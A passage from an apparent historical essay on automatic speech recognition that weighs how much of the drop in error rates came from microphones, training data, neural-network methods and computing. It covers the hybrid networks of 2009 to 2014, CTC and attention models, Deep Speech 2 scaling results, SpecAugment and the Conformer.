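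CHiME-9, held in 2026, reduces the role of large arrays. In one task, up to eight people hold as many as four conversations at once, and one entry combined panoramic video with a single channel of audio. Another task is to isolate a chosen speaker's voice for wearable devices with very little delay. In *Training Low-Latency Target Speech Extraction for Wearable Devices*, Hu, Nakatani and colleagues helped train a system for distant microphones by converting close-microphone recordings into the sound that the distant microphone should have picked up and using that as the training target.

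### Old recordings, new systems

The microphone comparisons show that microphones can greatly affect accuracy, but not that they drove the historical gains. Better microphones can't have directly improved results on Switchboard, because today's systems receive the same telephone sound as those of the 1990s. Lippmann puts the Switchboard error rate at about 67% in early tests and 40% by 1997, and attributes the drop to more training data, better adaptation and better modelling. Later systems achieved error rates below 6% on other calls from the same project.

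Casual speech, as well as the telephone, made these calls hard to recognize. In an experiment that Lippmann describes, people held similar conversations and later read transcripts of their own conversations aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings, so casual speech accounted for almost half of the errors.

Better microphones also contributed little to the gains on read speech. The Sphinx gains came on unchanged recordings, and Lippmann notes that Hub 3 used the same headset as the Resource Management and *Wall Street Journal* tests. ARPA's main tests of read speech had started with good microphones, so better ones could do little to lower the error rate.

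Better microphones could still have helped by improving the training speech. But clearer training recordings don't necessarily help with old telephone calls, as Carnegie Mellon found when its clean-speech models failed on noisy recordings. Some improvements, such as discriminative training, needed no new training speech. In *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, Woodland and Povey found that discriminative training significantly reduced errors on telephone conversations with up to 265 hours of training speech.

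The fixed-recordings argument applies only to these tests, not to the error rates people get in daily life, because their microphones did change. Early dictation worked best with a headset. Mobile phones later put a cheap, adequate microphone near most people's mouths, and smart speakers made it practical to give commands from across a room. Amazon's first Echo, released in 2014, had seven microphones for this purpose. The Hub 3 results suggest that better hardware and placement could prevent more than half of the errors for someone who would otherwise have used a poor desk microphone.

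Phones and smart speakers also let companies collect speech from the rooms, streets and cars where people would use their products. These recordings can be more valuable than cleaner studio ones. USTC cut its errors by 40% by training on speech that resembled what its recogniser would receive, and Carnegie Mellon had cut its errors by about half in 1995 by adding noise to its training speech. The recordings count as a contribution from data, but companies could collect them cheaply only because millions of people had already bought the microphones.

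## 2009 to 2014: deep neural networks, and how much data they were worth

In 2011, researchers at Microsoft cut the errors in transcripts of telephone conversations by a third, using training speech from the Switchboard collection of the early 1990s. They kept the HMM, the language model and the search. They changed only how the sounds were scored, replacing the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) with a deep neural network (DNN), which passes the sound through many layers of trained units. More speech and better microphones can't explain this gain, so it came from the network, the computers that trained it, or both.

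### How a network replaces the bell curves

A GMM takes one frame and gives the probability of that frame for each HMM state, while a DNN takes several frames and gives the probability of each state given those frames. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) describes a system whose input was the frame to be classified plus five frames on either side. With 39 numbers per frame, that makes 429 inputs.

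Each unit in a hidden layer adds up the outputs of the layer below, weighted by trained values, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}, \qquad x_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\, y_i$$

Suppose that a unit gives the high-frequency energy of an early frame a weight of 4 and that of a late frame a weight of −4, and that its constant $b_j$ is −2. If the early frame contains a hiss (1) and the late one doesn't (0), the total is 2 and the output is 0.88. If both frames contain a hiss, or neither does, the output is 0.12. The unit therefore detects the end of a hiss, which can't be done from a single frame. Higher layers combine the outputs of many such units.

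The last layer has one output for each context-dependent state, meaning the merged triphone states that HMM systems already used (also called senones). It scales its outputs so that they add up to 1. The HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state, not the reverse, so the recogniser applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(x \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(s)}$$

$P(x)$ drops out as before, so the recogniser only divides each output by $P(s)$, the share of training frames that belong to that state. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and an "s" state 0.3, but silence makes up 30% of the training frames and the "s" state only 1%, the scores are 2 for silence and 30 for the "s" state, which therefore fits the sound much better. Dahl and colleagues found this step very important when recordings contained long silences.

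Training the network requires a label giving the correct state for every frame. An existing GMM recogniser supplies these labels by finding the best path through the states of the correct transcript. Backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, then calculates how each weight affected the errors and adjusts it to reduce them. Huang, Baker and Reddy point out that this hybrid design let researchers keep using decades of HMM technology.

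Networks with many layers were hard to train from random weights. The remedy that revived them was pretraining, which builds one layer at a time and ignores the transcripts. The layer's units respond to some speech, and the program tries to reconstruct the speech from their responses. It then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\right)$$

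Here $v_i$ is an input, $h_j$ is a hidden unit, the brackets are averages and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. A weight rises if its input and unit are active together more often on real speech than on the reconstruction. Once a layer is trained, its outputs become the input for the next. Finally, backpropagation with labelled frames adjusts all the layers together.

### From phones to telephone calls

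*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, 2009), a workshop paper from the University of Toronto, applied this method to TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. The task was to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, rather than words. The error rate was 23.0%, according to *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition* (Lee and Lee, 2011). The best earlier result listed in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) was 24.4%.

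This was weak evidence for networks, because at about the same time other researchers used techniques from large-vocabulary recognition to cut a GMM system's error rate on TIMIT to 21.7%. The networks later reached 20.7%, partly because their input changed. GMMs work best when the numbers describing a frame are uncorrelated, so engineers had long processed the spectra to reduce the correlations. Networks don't need this processing, and they did better with the plainer spectra.

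Dahl joined Microsoft as an intern in 2010 and tried the method on voice search. The training set was 24 hours of real queries from mobile phones, such as "Denny's restaurant", with plenty of noise, music and hesitation. Queries averaged about two words, so the team measured the share of queries transcribed entirely correctly. The best GMM system scored 63.8% and the DNN 69.6%, so the DNN got 16% fewer queries wrong.

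The GMM baseline was a fair comparison. An earlier system had scored 62.9% on the task after training on 130 hours of transcribed speech and about 2,000 hours of queries that users had confirmed by clicking on a result. A GMM trained in the simplest way on the 24 hours alone scored 60.4%. The earlier system therefore scored 2.5 points higher with about 90 times as much speech, although Dahl and colleagues caution that the two systems may have differed in other ways.

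Seide, Li and Yu then moved to Switchboard in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), using 309 hours of training speech and 9,304 states instead of 761. Error fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Chang reported in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (2011), an article for Microsoft's research site, that the team had hoped to match the 16% to 20% relative reduction achieved in voice search and got 33%.

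### What the network was worth in hours of speech

Hinton and colleagues compared the Switchboard results with those of a GMM system trained on much more speech. Both tests below come from NIST. The 2000 test uses Switchboard calls, and the 2003 test uses calls from a later collection called Fisher.

| Acoustic model | Training speech | WER, Fisher calls | WER, Switchboard calls |
|---|---|---|---|
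| GMM | 309 hours | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| DNN | 309 hours | 18.5% | 16.1% |
| GMM, with speaker adaptation and several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6% | 17.1% |

On the Fisher calls, switching from a GMM to a DNN improved recognition as much as training the GMM on 6.5 times the speech and adding several other techniques. The large GMM system adapted to each speaker, processed each recording more than once and combined several candidate transcripts, while the DNN did none of this. Without these extras, the GMM would have needed even more speech to match the DNN, so 6.5 is a minimum for this test. If GMMs on telephone calls had improved with more speech at the rate of Moore's line for broadcast news, closing the 8.9-point gap with speech alone would have taken about 110 times as much, but this is a guess because the line comes from another task.

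The Fisher test favours the large GMM, which was trained on the Fisher collection. The Switchboard test favours the 309-hour systems, which were trained on Switchboard data that includes most of the test's speakers. This may be why the DNN is a full point ahead of the large GMM on Switchboard and level with it on Fisher. The comparison also counts only audio training data. The DNN did benefit from the larger collection as text, because the language model for both 309-hour systems was built using transcripts of the 2,000 hours of Fisher calls.

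Three organisations tested DNNs on large-vocabulary tasks. The DNNs made fewer errors than the GMM systems every time, but the margins varied widely. They made 16% fewer errors on one voice search task and about a third fewer on Switchboard. Jaitly and Nguyen (2012), in *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, trained a DNN on 5,870 hours of speech from Google's voice search, and it made 23% fewer errors than Google's GMM system, which was trained on far more speech. The reductions were only 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news, where the GMM systems had the benefit of speaker adaptation.

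IBM's broadcast news experiments show why the baseline matters. With 50 hours of speech, a GMM using better features from a neural network did as well as a full DNN that replaced the GMM. IBM tested two amounts of speech, so the network's contribution can be separated from that of the data.

| | 50 hours | 430 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before discriminative training: GMM alone | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Before discriminative training: with network | 20.6% | 17.6% |
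| After discriminative training and more adaptation: GMM alone | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| After discriminative training and more adaptation: with network | 17.5% | 15.5% |

If a GMM's error fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours of speech, it would have needed about seven times as much speech to match the network before discriminative training, and less than three times as much afterwards. Engineers had already found other ways to get part of the network's improvement. In the finished systems, the network accounts for 0.9 points of the total gain and the additional speech for 2.4, averaged over the two possible orders of adding them.

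Here, more speech made the network less useful, perhaps because IBM tripled the number of bell curves for the larger collection but kept the network's 384 outputs. The claim that DNNs were worth six times the data is therefore true of telephone conversations and the particular GMMs in that table, but would be too high for broadcast news.

### Which changes mattered

Training was so slow at first that nobody could test every part of the method, and much of the original design was guesswork. Later experiments tested the parts separately. This table shows how versions of the Switchboard system, all trained on 309 hours of speech, performed on the Fisher calls.

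| Model | Weights (millions) | WER |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame of input | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| + five frames on either side | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers instead of one | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| + new frame labels from the network itself | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| + two thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5% |

A large network with one layer and one frame of input was worse than the GMM. Adding the neighbouring frames made it better than the GMM, and using more layers, without more weights, then removed almost a quarter of the remaining errors. More layers also worked better than a wider layer in voice search, where five layers of 2,000 units scored 70.3% on the practice set, compared with 68.6% for a single layer of 16,000, and took slightly less memory.

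In voice search, the most important change was predicting context-dependent states instead of plain phones, a change the Switchboard table leaves out. With one hidden layer, this raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.1%, compared with 65.5% for the best GMM. Researchers had commonly assumed that a network could not learn thousands of such states. Predicting them also required a much bigger network. In the Switchboard system, 19 million of the 45 million weights connect the last hidden layer to the 9,304 outputs.

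Pretraining, the most conspicuous novelty, mattered least when there was plenty of transcribed speech. On TIMIT, a six-layer network had an error rate of 22.4% with pretraining and 23.4% without it. In voice search, pretraining raised accuracy by 1.4 points in a network with two hidden layers and by almost nothing in a network with one. On Switchboard, it lowered WER by less than a point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers. Hinton and colleagues, who included the method's inventors, concluded that carefully choosing the initial random weights could have much the same effect. They still expected pretraining to help with languages that have little transcribed speech.

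Deep networks also made some hand-built processing less necessary. *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) tested adjustments that engineers had developed for GMMs. One of them rescales frequencies to account for differences in vocal tract length. Hinton and colleagues report that such adjustments helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because a deep network learns something similar in its lower layers.

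The networks did not fix the fault that Wegmann and Gillick had found in 2010. The HMM still multiplied the scores of neighbouring frames as though each were separate evidence, and because each score now used 11 frames of input, each frame counted towards 11 scores. Dahl and colleagues called the handling of time in both kinds of system very crude. The networks still removed a third of the errors on Switchboard, so this fault had not been the only cause of errors.

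### Why the networks of 1990 had not won

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had built hybrids of networks and HMMs by 1990, and they too divided the network's outputs by the frequency of each state. Tony Robinson at Cambridge used recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one frame to the next. Dahl and colleagues write that such hybrids looked promising in the mid-1990s. On TIMIT, a recurrent network had an error rate of 26.1%, close to the 25.6% of a triphone GMM system.

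Most of the early networks had a single hidden layer and predicted phones without their context. Some researchers added context by having the network predict the phone and its context separately and multiplying the two probabilities, but this brought only small gains. Networks trained by backpropagation from random weights rarely benefited from more than two hidden layers. GMMs kept improving and were easier to adapt to a new speaker. Dong Yu, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Chang that discriminative training had put GMMs ahead of networks on large vocabularies. From about 1999, many researchers who worked on networks used them to supply extra features to a GMM.

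The voice search and Switchboard experiments included a near-repeat of the old design on modern computers. A network with one hidden layer and plain phones as outputs did six points worse than the GMM in voice search. With context-dependent states as outputs and neighbouring frames as input, a one-hidden-layer network did 2.6 points better than the GMM there and 1.7 points better on Switchboard. Mid-1990s researchers could have had a better recogniser if they had chosen different outputs and been able to train a network that large.

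Researchers in the early 1990s almost certainly couldn't have trained a network with 45 million weights on 309 hours of speech. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each frame, and 309 hours contain 111 million frames, so one pass takes about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations. A computer that managed 100 million a second, which was fast for a workstation of the time, would have needed nine and a half years for one pass, and training takes several. Lack of speech was a smaller obstacle, because the Switchboard recordings already existed and 24 hours were enough for the voice search system.

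### Days instead of months

GMM training divides easily among many computers, because each can process its own share of the recordings and the results can be added up at the end. Network training doesn't divide as easily, because each adjustment to the weights has to start from the result of the last. The voice search program adjusted the weights after every 256 frames, so twelve passes through 24 hours of speech took about 400,000 consecutive adjustments.

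But the work within each step is mostly multiplying large matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for computer games, do many such multiplications at once. Dahl and colleagues trained their best network in about four days on a workstation with one GPU, an NVIDIA Tesla C1060 with 240 cores. They estimated that the same computer would have taken about three months without it, since the GPU made training around 30 times faster.

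The team compared dozens of designs. At three months per network, they could have trained only four of the largest ones in a year. The Switchboard network took about 20 days to train on a GPU. If the speedup was similar, an ordinary processor would have needed more than a year and a half.

Nearly all the extra computing was for training. On an ordinary processor, the voice search DNN took 0.67 seconds to recognise a second of speech, compared with 0.54 seconds for the GMM.

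None of these experiments gave the GMM as much computing as the network, so the 309-hour comparison holds the amount of speech fixed but not the computing. Extra computing alone may not have let the GMM catch up, because more bell curves need more speech to train them. The GMM system trained on 2,000 hours used 102 million parameters to reach the accuracy the slimmed-down DNN reached with 15 million. But nobody measured what a GMM could have done with 20 days on a GPU.

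### Algorithm, hardware or old idea

The best argument for an algorithmic advance is that error fell by a third on the same speech with the same language model. In a 2013 conference talk, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide put the reduction on Switchboard at over 40% by then and called it arguably the largest gain from a single technology in the field. That may be right for conversational speech, but on easier speech the two extra codebooks in Sphinx had removed 63% of the errors with the word-pair grammar.

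On the other hand, the hybrid approach was already twenty years old, pretraining turned out to be unnecessary, and the Switchboard network would have been impractical without GPUs. A prediction in 1995 that neural networks would outperform other methods once computers were fast enough would have been largely right.

The one-layer Switchboard network helps to choose between these views. It was roughly the old design at a new size, with as many weights as the seven-layer version and therefore about the same arithmetic for each frame. It beat the GMM by 1.7 points, while the finished DNN beat it by 8.9. Faster computers running something like the 1990 design would therefore have produced about a fifth of the gain. Even that overstates the hardware's contribution, because the one-layer network had context-dependent outputs that most of the old ones lacked. The other four fifths came mainly from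 depth, which was useful only to people with enough computing power to train a deep network.

The hybrid was an old idea that cheap computing made practical, but the whole improvement also depended on knowing how to use that computing. According to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), deep networks were by then a central part of nearly all the best systems.

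*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) lists huge collections of transcribed speech, GPUs and better algorithms as the main drivers of progress in the decade after 2010. The 2011 result on Switchboard did not rely on new speech, but the networks could make good use of it. When the Microsoft team doubled the transcribed speech for voice search from 24 to 48 hours, the DNN's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.7%, nearly as large a gain as the earlier systems had made with 90 times as much speech.

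## 2014 to 2021: single-network recognisers and the measured effect of more data

Hybrid recognisers still relied on a pronouncing dictionary, a list of merged triphone states, and frame labels from an older GMM system. From about 2014, laboratories began replacing all of these with end-to-end models that turn spectra directly into letters. Early versions needed far more transcribed speech than hybrids did. Researchers at the companies building them measured the effect of training on more speech, using up to 23,000 hours.

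### Training without frame labels

A transcript gives the letters but not when the speaker reached each one. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006, handles this by considering every possible timing. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol, the blank. To produce text, the program merges adjacent repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If "-" is the blank, the six frame labels "cc-aat" become "cat". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, so "hel-lo" becomes "hello". Without the blank, the result would be "helo".

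Suppose that someone says "at" in three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

| | a | t | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Frame 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five strings of labels reduce to "at": "aat" (with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168), "att" (0.126), "a-t" (0.126), "at-" (0.063) and "-at" (0.048). The probability of the transcript is their total, 0.531. In general,

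$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

where the sum runs over every alignment $A$ that reduces to the transcript $Y$. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total for the correct transcripts.

*Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives a formula for the number of possible alignments between letters and frames, which is 84 for "cat" in six frames and more than $10^{40}$ for 50 letters in 100 frames. The program avoids listing them all by merging partial alignments that have reached the same point, as HMM training does. Hannun also shows that CTC is close to an HMM with a particular layout of states. The practical difference is that CTC doesn't need a GMM system to label the frames first.

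CTC's main weakness is that it predicts each frame's label independently of the others, given the audio. For example, the spoken words "triple A" can be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the second should be "A" and not the "r" of "triple", but CTC cannot represent this dependence.

### Attention models and transducers

An attention model does represent it. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the frames into vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_T$. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one letter at a time. Before each letter $u$, it gives every vector a weight and takes the average:

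$$c_u = \sum_t \alpha_{u,t}\, h_t$$

It then predicts the letter from $c_u$ and the letters already output. The weights $\alpha_{u,t}$ usually peak around the sound being transcribed, but they don't have to move steadily forward, so these models sometimes skip or repeat words. The average also covers the whole recording, so a standard attention model can't start to output text until the speaker has finished.

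The transducer, proposed in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012), combines features of both. Like CTC, it goes through the frames in order. At each step it either writes a letter or moves on to the next frame, depending on the current frame and the letters written so far. It can therefore write while the person is still talking. In his history of the field, Hannun points to a Google transducer that ran on the user's device and was nearly as accurate as a recogniser on a server.

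### Fewer hand-built parts, more speech

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a CTC system that the Chinese company Baidu built for English and Mandarin. It had no dictionary, no triphone states and no adjustment to individual speakers. The Mandarin version output about 6,000 different characters directly, and its developers did not have to model the language's tones. The system still used much of the older design, including spectra as input, beam search and an n-gram language model trained on web text. The language model cut the error rate of one English network from 14.93% to 9.52%.

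A pronunciation dictionary lists how "though", "through" and "tough" sound. A network that outputs letters without using a dictionary has to learn such spellings from enough spoken examples of each word, or of similar words, which is probably one reason the new systems needed more training speech.

Results on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of read audiobooks, show how large the difference was. Athena's *WER are we?*, a copy of a public table of results, lists a 2015 hybrid with error rates of 5.51% on the easier test recordings and 13.97% on the harder ones. Deep Speech 2 scored only slightly better, at 5.33% and 13.25%, after training on 11,940 hours that included LibriSpeech. The comparison is a little unfair to Deep Speech 2, which Baidu's team did not tune for audiobooks. But in 2019, when researchers trained both kinds of system on LibriSpeech alone, a hybrid still made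 15% fewer errors than an attention model on the easier recordings and 40% fewer on the harder ones. With only 100 hours of training speech, the hybrid's lead was even larger.

### What 12,000 hours bought

Amodei and colleagues trained the same network, with 68 million weights, on random samples of the English collection. They tested it on a set of mostly read speech and on a much noisier set.

| Hours of training speech | WER, regular | WER, noisy |
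|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

They describe the pattern as a power law, in which ten times the speech removes about 40% of the errors. With a floor added, the formula is

$$E = a D^{-b} + c$$

where $E$ is the error rate and $D$ the hours of speech. The offset $a$ sets the general level of error, the slope $b$ sets how fast error falls, and the floor $c$ is the error that would remain however much speech the network had.

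If we ignore the floor, a tenfold increase in speech that leaves 60% of the errors gives $10^{-b} = 0.6$, so $b = -\log_{10} 0.6 \approx 0.22$. Halving the error then takes $2^{1/b}$, or about 23 times, as much speech. Starting from 12,000 hours, Baidu would have needed roughly 270,000. The ARPA laboratories' square-root rule was also a power law, but its slope was 0.5, so four times as much speech halved the error. Moore's straight line, which removes a fixed number of points per tenfold increase, fits these results badly, since the first tenfold increase removed 15 points on the regular test and the second only 5.

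A pure power law doesn't fit perfectly either. The first tenfold increase in data removed 53% of the errors on the regular test, and the second removed 39%. A power law with a floor of 5.6% and a slope of 0.46 comes within about 0.1 percentage points of all five results, though a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit five points rather easily. For another tenfold increase, the 40% rule predicts an error rate of 5.1%, while the formula with a floor predicts 6.6%. If the 5.6% floor is right, no amount of additional speech would halve the error.

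That floor may well be a limit of the network rather than of the speech, because all five runs used a network of the same size. On the full collection, enlarging a similar design from 70 to 100 million weights lowered its error from 8.44% to 7.73%. In another series, raising the number of weights from 18 to 100 million cut error from 10.59% to 7.78%. By the 40% rule, using four times as much speech would give about the same reduction.

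Better network design reduced errors without adding weights. A network with 38 million weights and one recurrent layer had an error rate of 13.55%. A network with the same number of weights, but with seven recurrent layers and batch normalisation, which keeps the size of each layer's inputs steady during training, had an error rate of 9.52%. By the same rule, training on about five times as much speech would have given the same improvement.

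Baidu used an earlier CTC network to prepare about 3,600 hours of the English speech, which came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. The process lined up the transcripts with the sound, cut the recordings into short pieces and discarded the bad ones. This lowered the error rate of the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the pieces. One training run would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, but Baidu's software reduced this to three to five days by spreading the work over 8 or 16 GPUs.

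Amodei and colleagues suspected that the variety of speakers, rooms, noises and microphones was as important as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to test this. The number of speakers had mattered little in the ARPA work, but those speakers all read similar sentences in quiet rooms. Deep Speech 2's error rate was 7.55% on American and Canadian accents and 22.44% on Indian ones, which suggests that its 11,940 hours covered some speakers much better than others. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argued that collecting more transcribed speech alone would probably not fix this. A good recogniser for American English already took more than 5,000 hours, and nobody could collect that much for every accent.

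### Did a new design change the slope?

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used the same Baidu collection to compare a CTC network with an attention model. They looked for the best network size for each amount of speech, and measured character errors without a language model. The two designs had different offsets but the same slope, 0.299 to within 0.7%, so ten times as much speech halved the character error of either one.

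This slope is steeper than the 0.22 from Deep Speech 2. Letting the network grow with the data is one probable reason, but counting characters and leaving out the language model could also have changed the slope.

If old and new methods share a slope, dividing the credit becomes much easier. The new method removes the same share of errors at every amount of speech, so it no longer matters whether the method or the data came first, as long as the gains are counted as relative reductions. The data-equivalent gain is also the same everywhere:

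$$m = \left(\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b}$$

With a slope of 0.3, a method that removes 20% of the errors is always worth about twice the speech.

Earlier experiments had not shown this pattern. IBM's neural network for broadcast news, for example, had helped less when there was more speech. Hestness and colleagues compared only two designs, both recurrent networks from the same few years and both large enough for their data. Even then, the CTC network drifted above its line at the largest amounts of speech because it was harder to train.

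A network's size limited how much speech it could use. A network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at around 860. Benefiting from more speech beyond these limits required a bigger network, which needs more computing for every hour of speech it trains on. The slope of 0.299 therefore reflects both more speech and more computing, although the horizontal axis shows only speech.

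### What the floor means

Hestness and colleagues expect a floor on the error rate mainly because some recordings don't contain enough information to determine the words and some reference transcripts are wrong. They had not reached this floor on any real task. A network that is too small also produces a plateau, which looks the same on a graph. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that theorists had by then explained the power law but not the levelling off.

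Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, tried to measure a floor directly. At Amazon, they had 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands from people's homes. Their networks predicted the next ten frames of sound, and the loss was the distance between the prediction and the real frames. They trained 21 Transformers, networks in which attention connects each frame to others in the recording, and varied both the number of weights $N$ and the hours $D$. One formula fitted all of them:

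$$L(N,D) = \left[ L_\infty^{1/\alpha} + \left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha} + \left(\frac{D_C}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D/\alpha} \right]^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the floor for the loss, and the other constants come from the fit. Reducing the gap between the loss and this floor by 5% takes 14 times as much speech when the amount of speech is the limiting factor, or 25 times as many weights when the size of the network is.

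They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, as training compute grew. Both models' loss approached the same floor, which suggests that the floor comes from the recordings and not from the design. Doubling the compute removed 12.7% of the Transformer's loss above the floor and 10.9% of the LSTM's, so halving that loss would take 34 times the compute for the Transformer and 64 times for the LSTM. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer gained more from scale, contrary to the pattern that Hestness and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because Hestness and colleagues measured improvement against the amount of speech rather than compute, and did not test a Transformer on speech.

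Nobody can know what a speaker will say next, so a high minimum error in predicting upcoming sound is little evidence of how low the word error rate (WER) in transcription can go. Droppo and Elibol left the link to recognition for later work. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) cites one such study, in which scaling laws for large multilingual recognisers predicted recognition accuracy reasonably well.

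Their choice to vary network size and the amount of speech separately was important. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), which fits the same formula to language models, shows that when data grows in proportion to network size and the two slopes are similar, the terms for size and data nearly merge and the fit can't separate their contributions. Laboratories that scaled both together therefore can't work out each one's contribution afterwards from their error rates.

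### The same 960 hours

LibriSpeech allows the opposite experiment, in which the transcribed speech stays the same and everything else changes. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues released it free of charge in *Librispeech* (2015), with a fixed 960-hour training part and fixed test parts. Laboratories also share the text of 14,500 public-domain books for training language models, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech language models, vocabulary and G2P models*.

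*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) described a way to improve training by altering existing recordings. Each time a recording is used, the program blanks out a few randomly chosen blocks of time and bands of frequency, and stretches the spectra slightly. The network might lose the hiss of an "s" on one pass and the following vowel on the next, so it has to learn to use several cues for each word. Because the alterations change on every pass, it is also harder for a large network to memorise the training set. The method adds no recordings, so it counts here as an algorithm. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) found that it also worked better than older ways of altering recordings when speech was plentiful.

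A year later, Gulati, Qin and colleagues at Google changed the network instead. Their *Conformer* (2020) combined attention, which can connect sounds far apart in a recording, with convolution, which picks up local detail by applying the same small filter to each group of neighbouring frames. The table gives error rates on LibriSpeech's harder test recordings for systems trained on its 960 hours of speech.

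| System | Year | WER |
|---|---|---|
| GMM with an HMM | 2015 | 22.49% |
| Deep network with an HMM | 2015 | 13.97% |
| Convolutional network that writes letters | 2017 | 14.5% |
| Best hybrid before SpecAugment | by 2019 | 7.5% |
| Attention model with SpecAugment | 2019 | 5.8% |
| Small Conformer, 10 million weights | 2020 | 6.3% |
| Full-size Conformer | 2020 | 3.9% |

The SpecAugment and full-size Conformer results include a separate language model. Without it, the error rates were 6.8% and 4.3%, so most of the improvement came from the networks that processed the sound.

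End-to-end models account for only part of the improvement. In 2017 one end-to-end model still had a slightly higher error rate than the 2015 hybrid, and the error rate of hybrids then fell by nearly half. Kaldi's *Librispeech ASR model* (2020), an openly available HMM system, reached an error rate of 8.92%, partly by training on copies of the recordings at different speeds.

The Conformer's own contribution is also hard to judge from headline scores. *Recent Developments on ESPnet Toolkit Boosted by Conformer* (2020) compared it with a plain Transformer on 25 collections. On one Mandarin collection, the character error rate was 6.7% for the Transformer and 4.7% for the Conformer. However, the Transformer's training recordings were altered only in speed, while the Conformer's were also altered with SpecAugment, so part of the difference came from SpecAugment.

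The error rate on Switchboard also fell by more than half with essentially the same transcribed training recordings. The DNN of 2011, trained on about 300 hours, had an error rate of 16.1% on the Switchboard calls in NIST's 2000 test. Park and colleagues reported 6.8% in 2019. Language models improved over those years too, but the 2019 system scored 7.2% even without a separate language model.

### How much of the fall was method

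Between the 2015 hybrid and the Conformer, error fell by 72% on the harder LibriSpeech recordings and by 66% on the easier ones, from 5.51% to 1.9%. Neither more transcribed speech nor better microphones explains any of this improvement. The remaining explanations are better methods, more computing power and any gains from better language models trained on the same books.

Greater computing power is difficult to rule out as a cause of the improvement. A larger network takes more computation to train, and SpecAugment allows for more computation because a network can go through the recordings many more times before it starts to memorise them. A clean test would train the 2015 hybrid with as much computation as the Conformer, but none of the published scores come from such a test.

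The small Conformer gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement was possible without a larger model or more computation per pass. It has 10 million weights, about a third of the number of parameters in the 2011 Switchboard GMM. At six operations per weight per frame, one pass through LibriSpeech would take about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, less than one pass for the 2011 Switchboard network. Yet the small Conformer achieved 76% of the fall in error rate from 13.97% to 3.9%, measured in percentage points, or 62% measured in relative reductions. It also did better than a much larger network on the easier recordings, with an error rate of 2.7%. *Jasper* (2019) describes a convolutional network with 333 million weights that scored 2.95% on them, even with a strong language model.

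About two thirds of the improvement therefore seems to have come from new methods, without a large network. The rest came from bigger networks, which needed both the new designs and the computing power. The two-thirds estimate could be too high if the small Conformer was trained with very many passes through the data. The fall in error rates may also overstate the benefit of the new methods, because laboratories spent five years choosing whatever worked on these particular audiobooks. By 2021 Hannun thought that error rates on LibriSpeech had levelled off and that further gains on it no longer meant much in practice.

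If the 2015 hybrid's errors had fallen with added data at the rates measured at Baidu, without levelling off, it would have needed 70 to 320 times as much speech to match the Conformer. That is a long extrapolation, but Deep Speech 2 allows a direct comparison. It trained on the same 960 hours and about 11,000 more, yet made more than three times as many errors as the Conformer on the harder recordings.

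## 2019 to 2026: unlabelled audio, web-scale transcripts and language models

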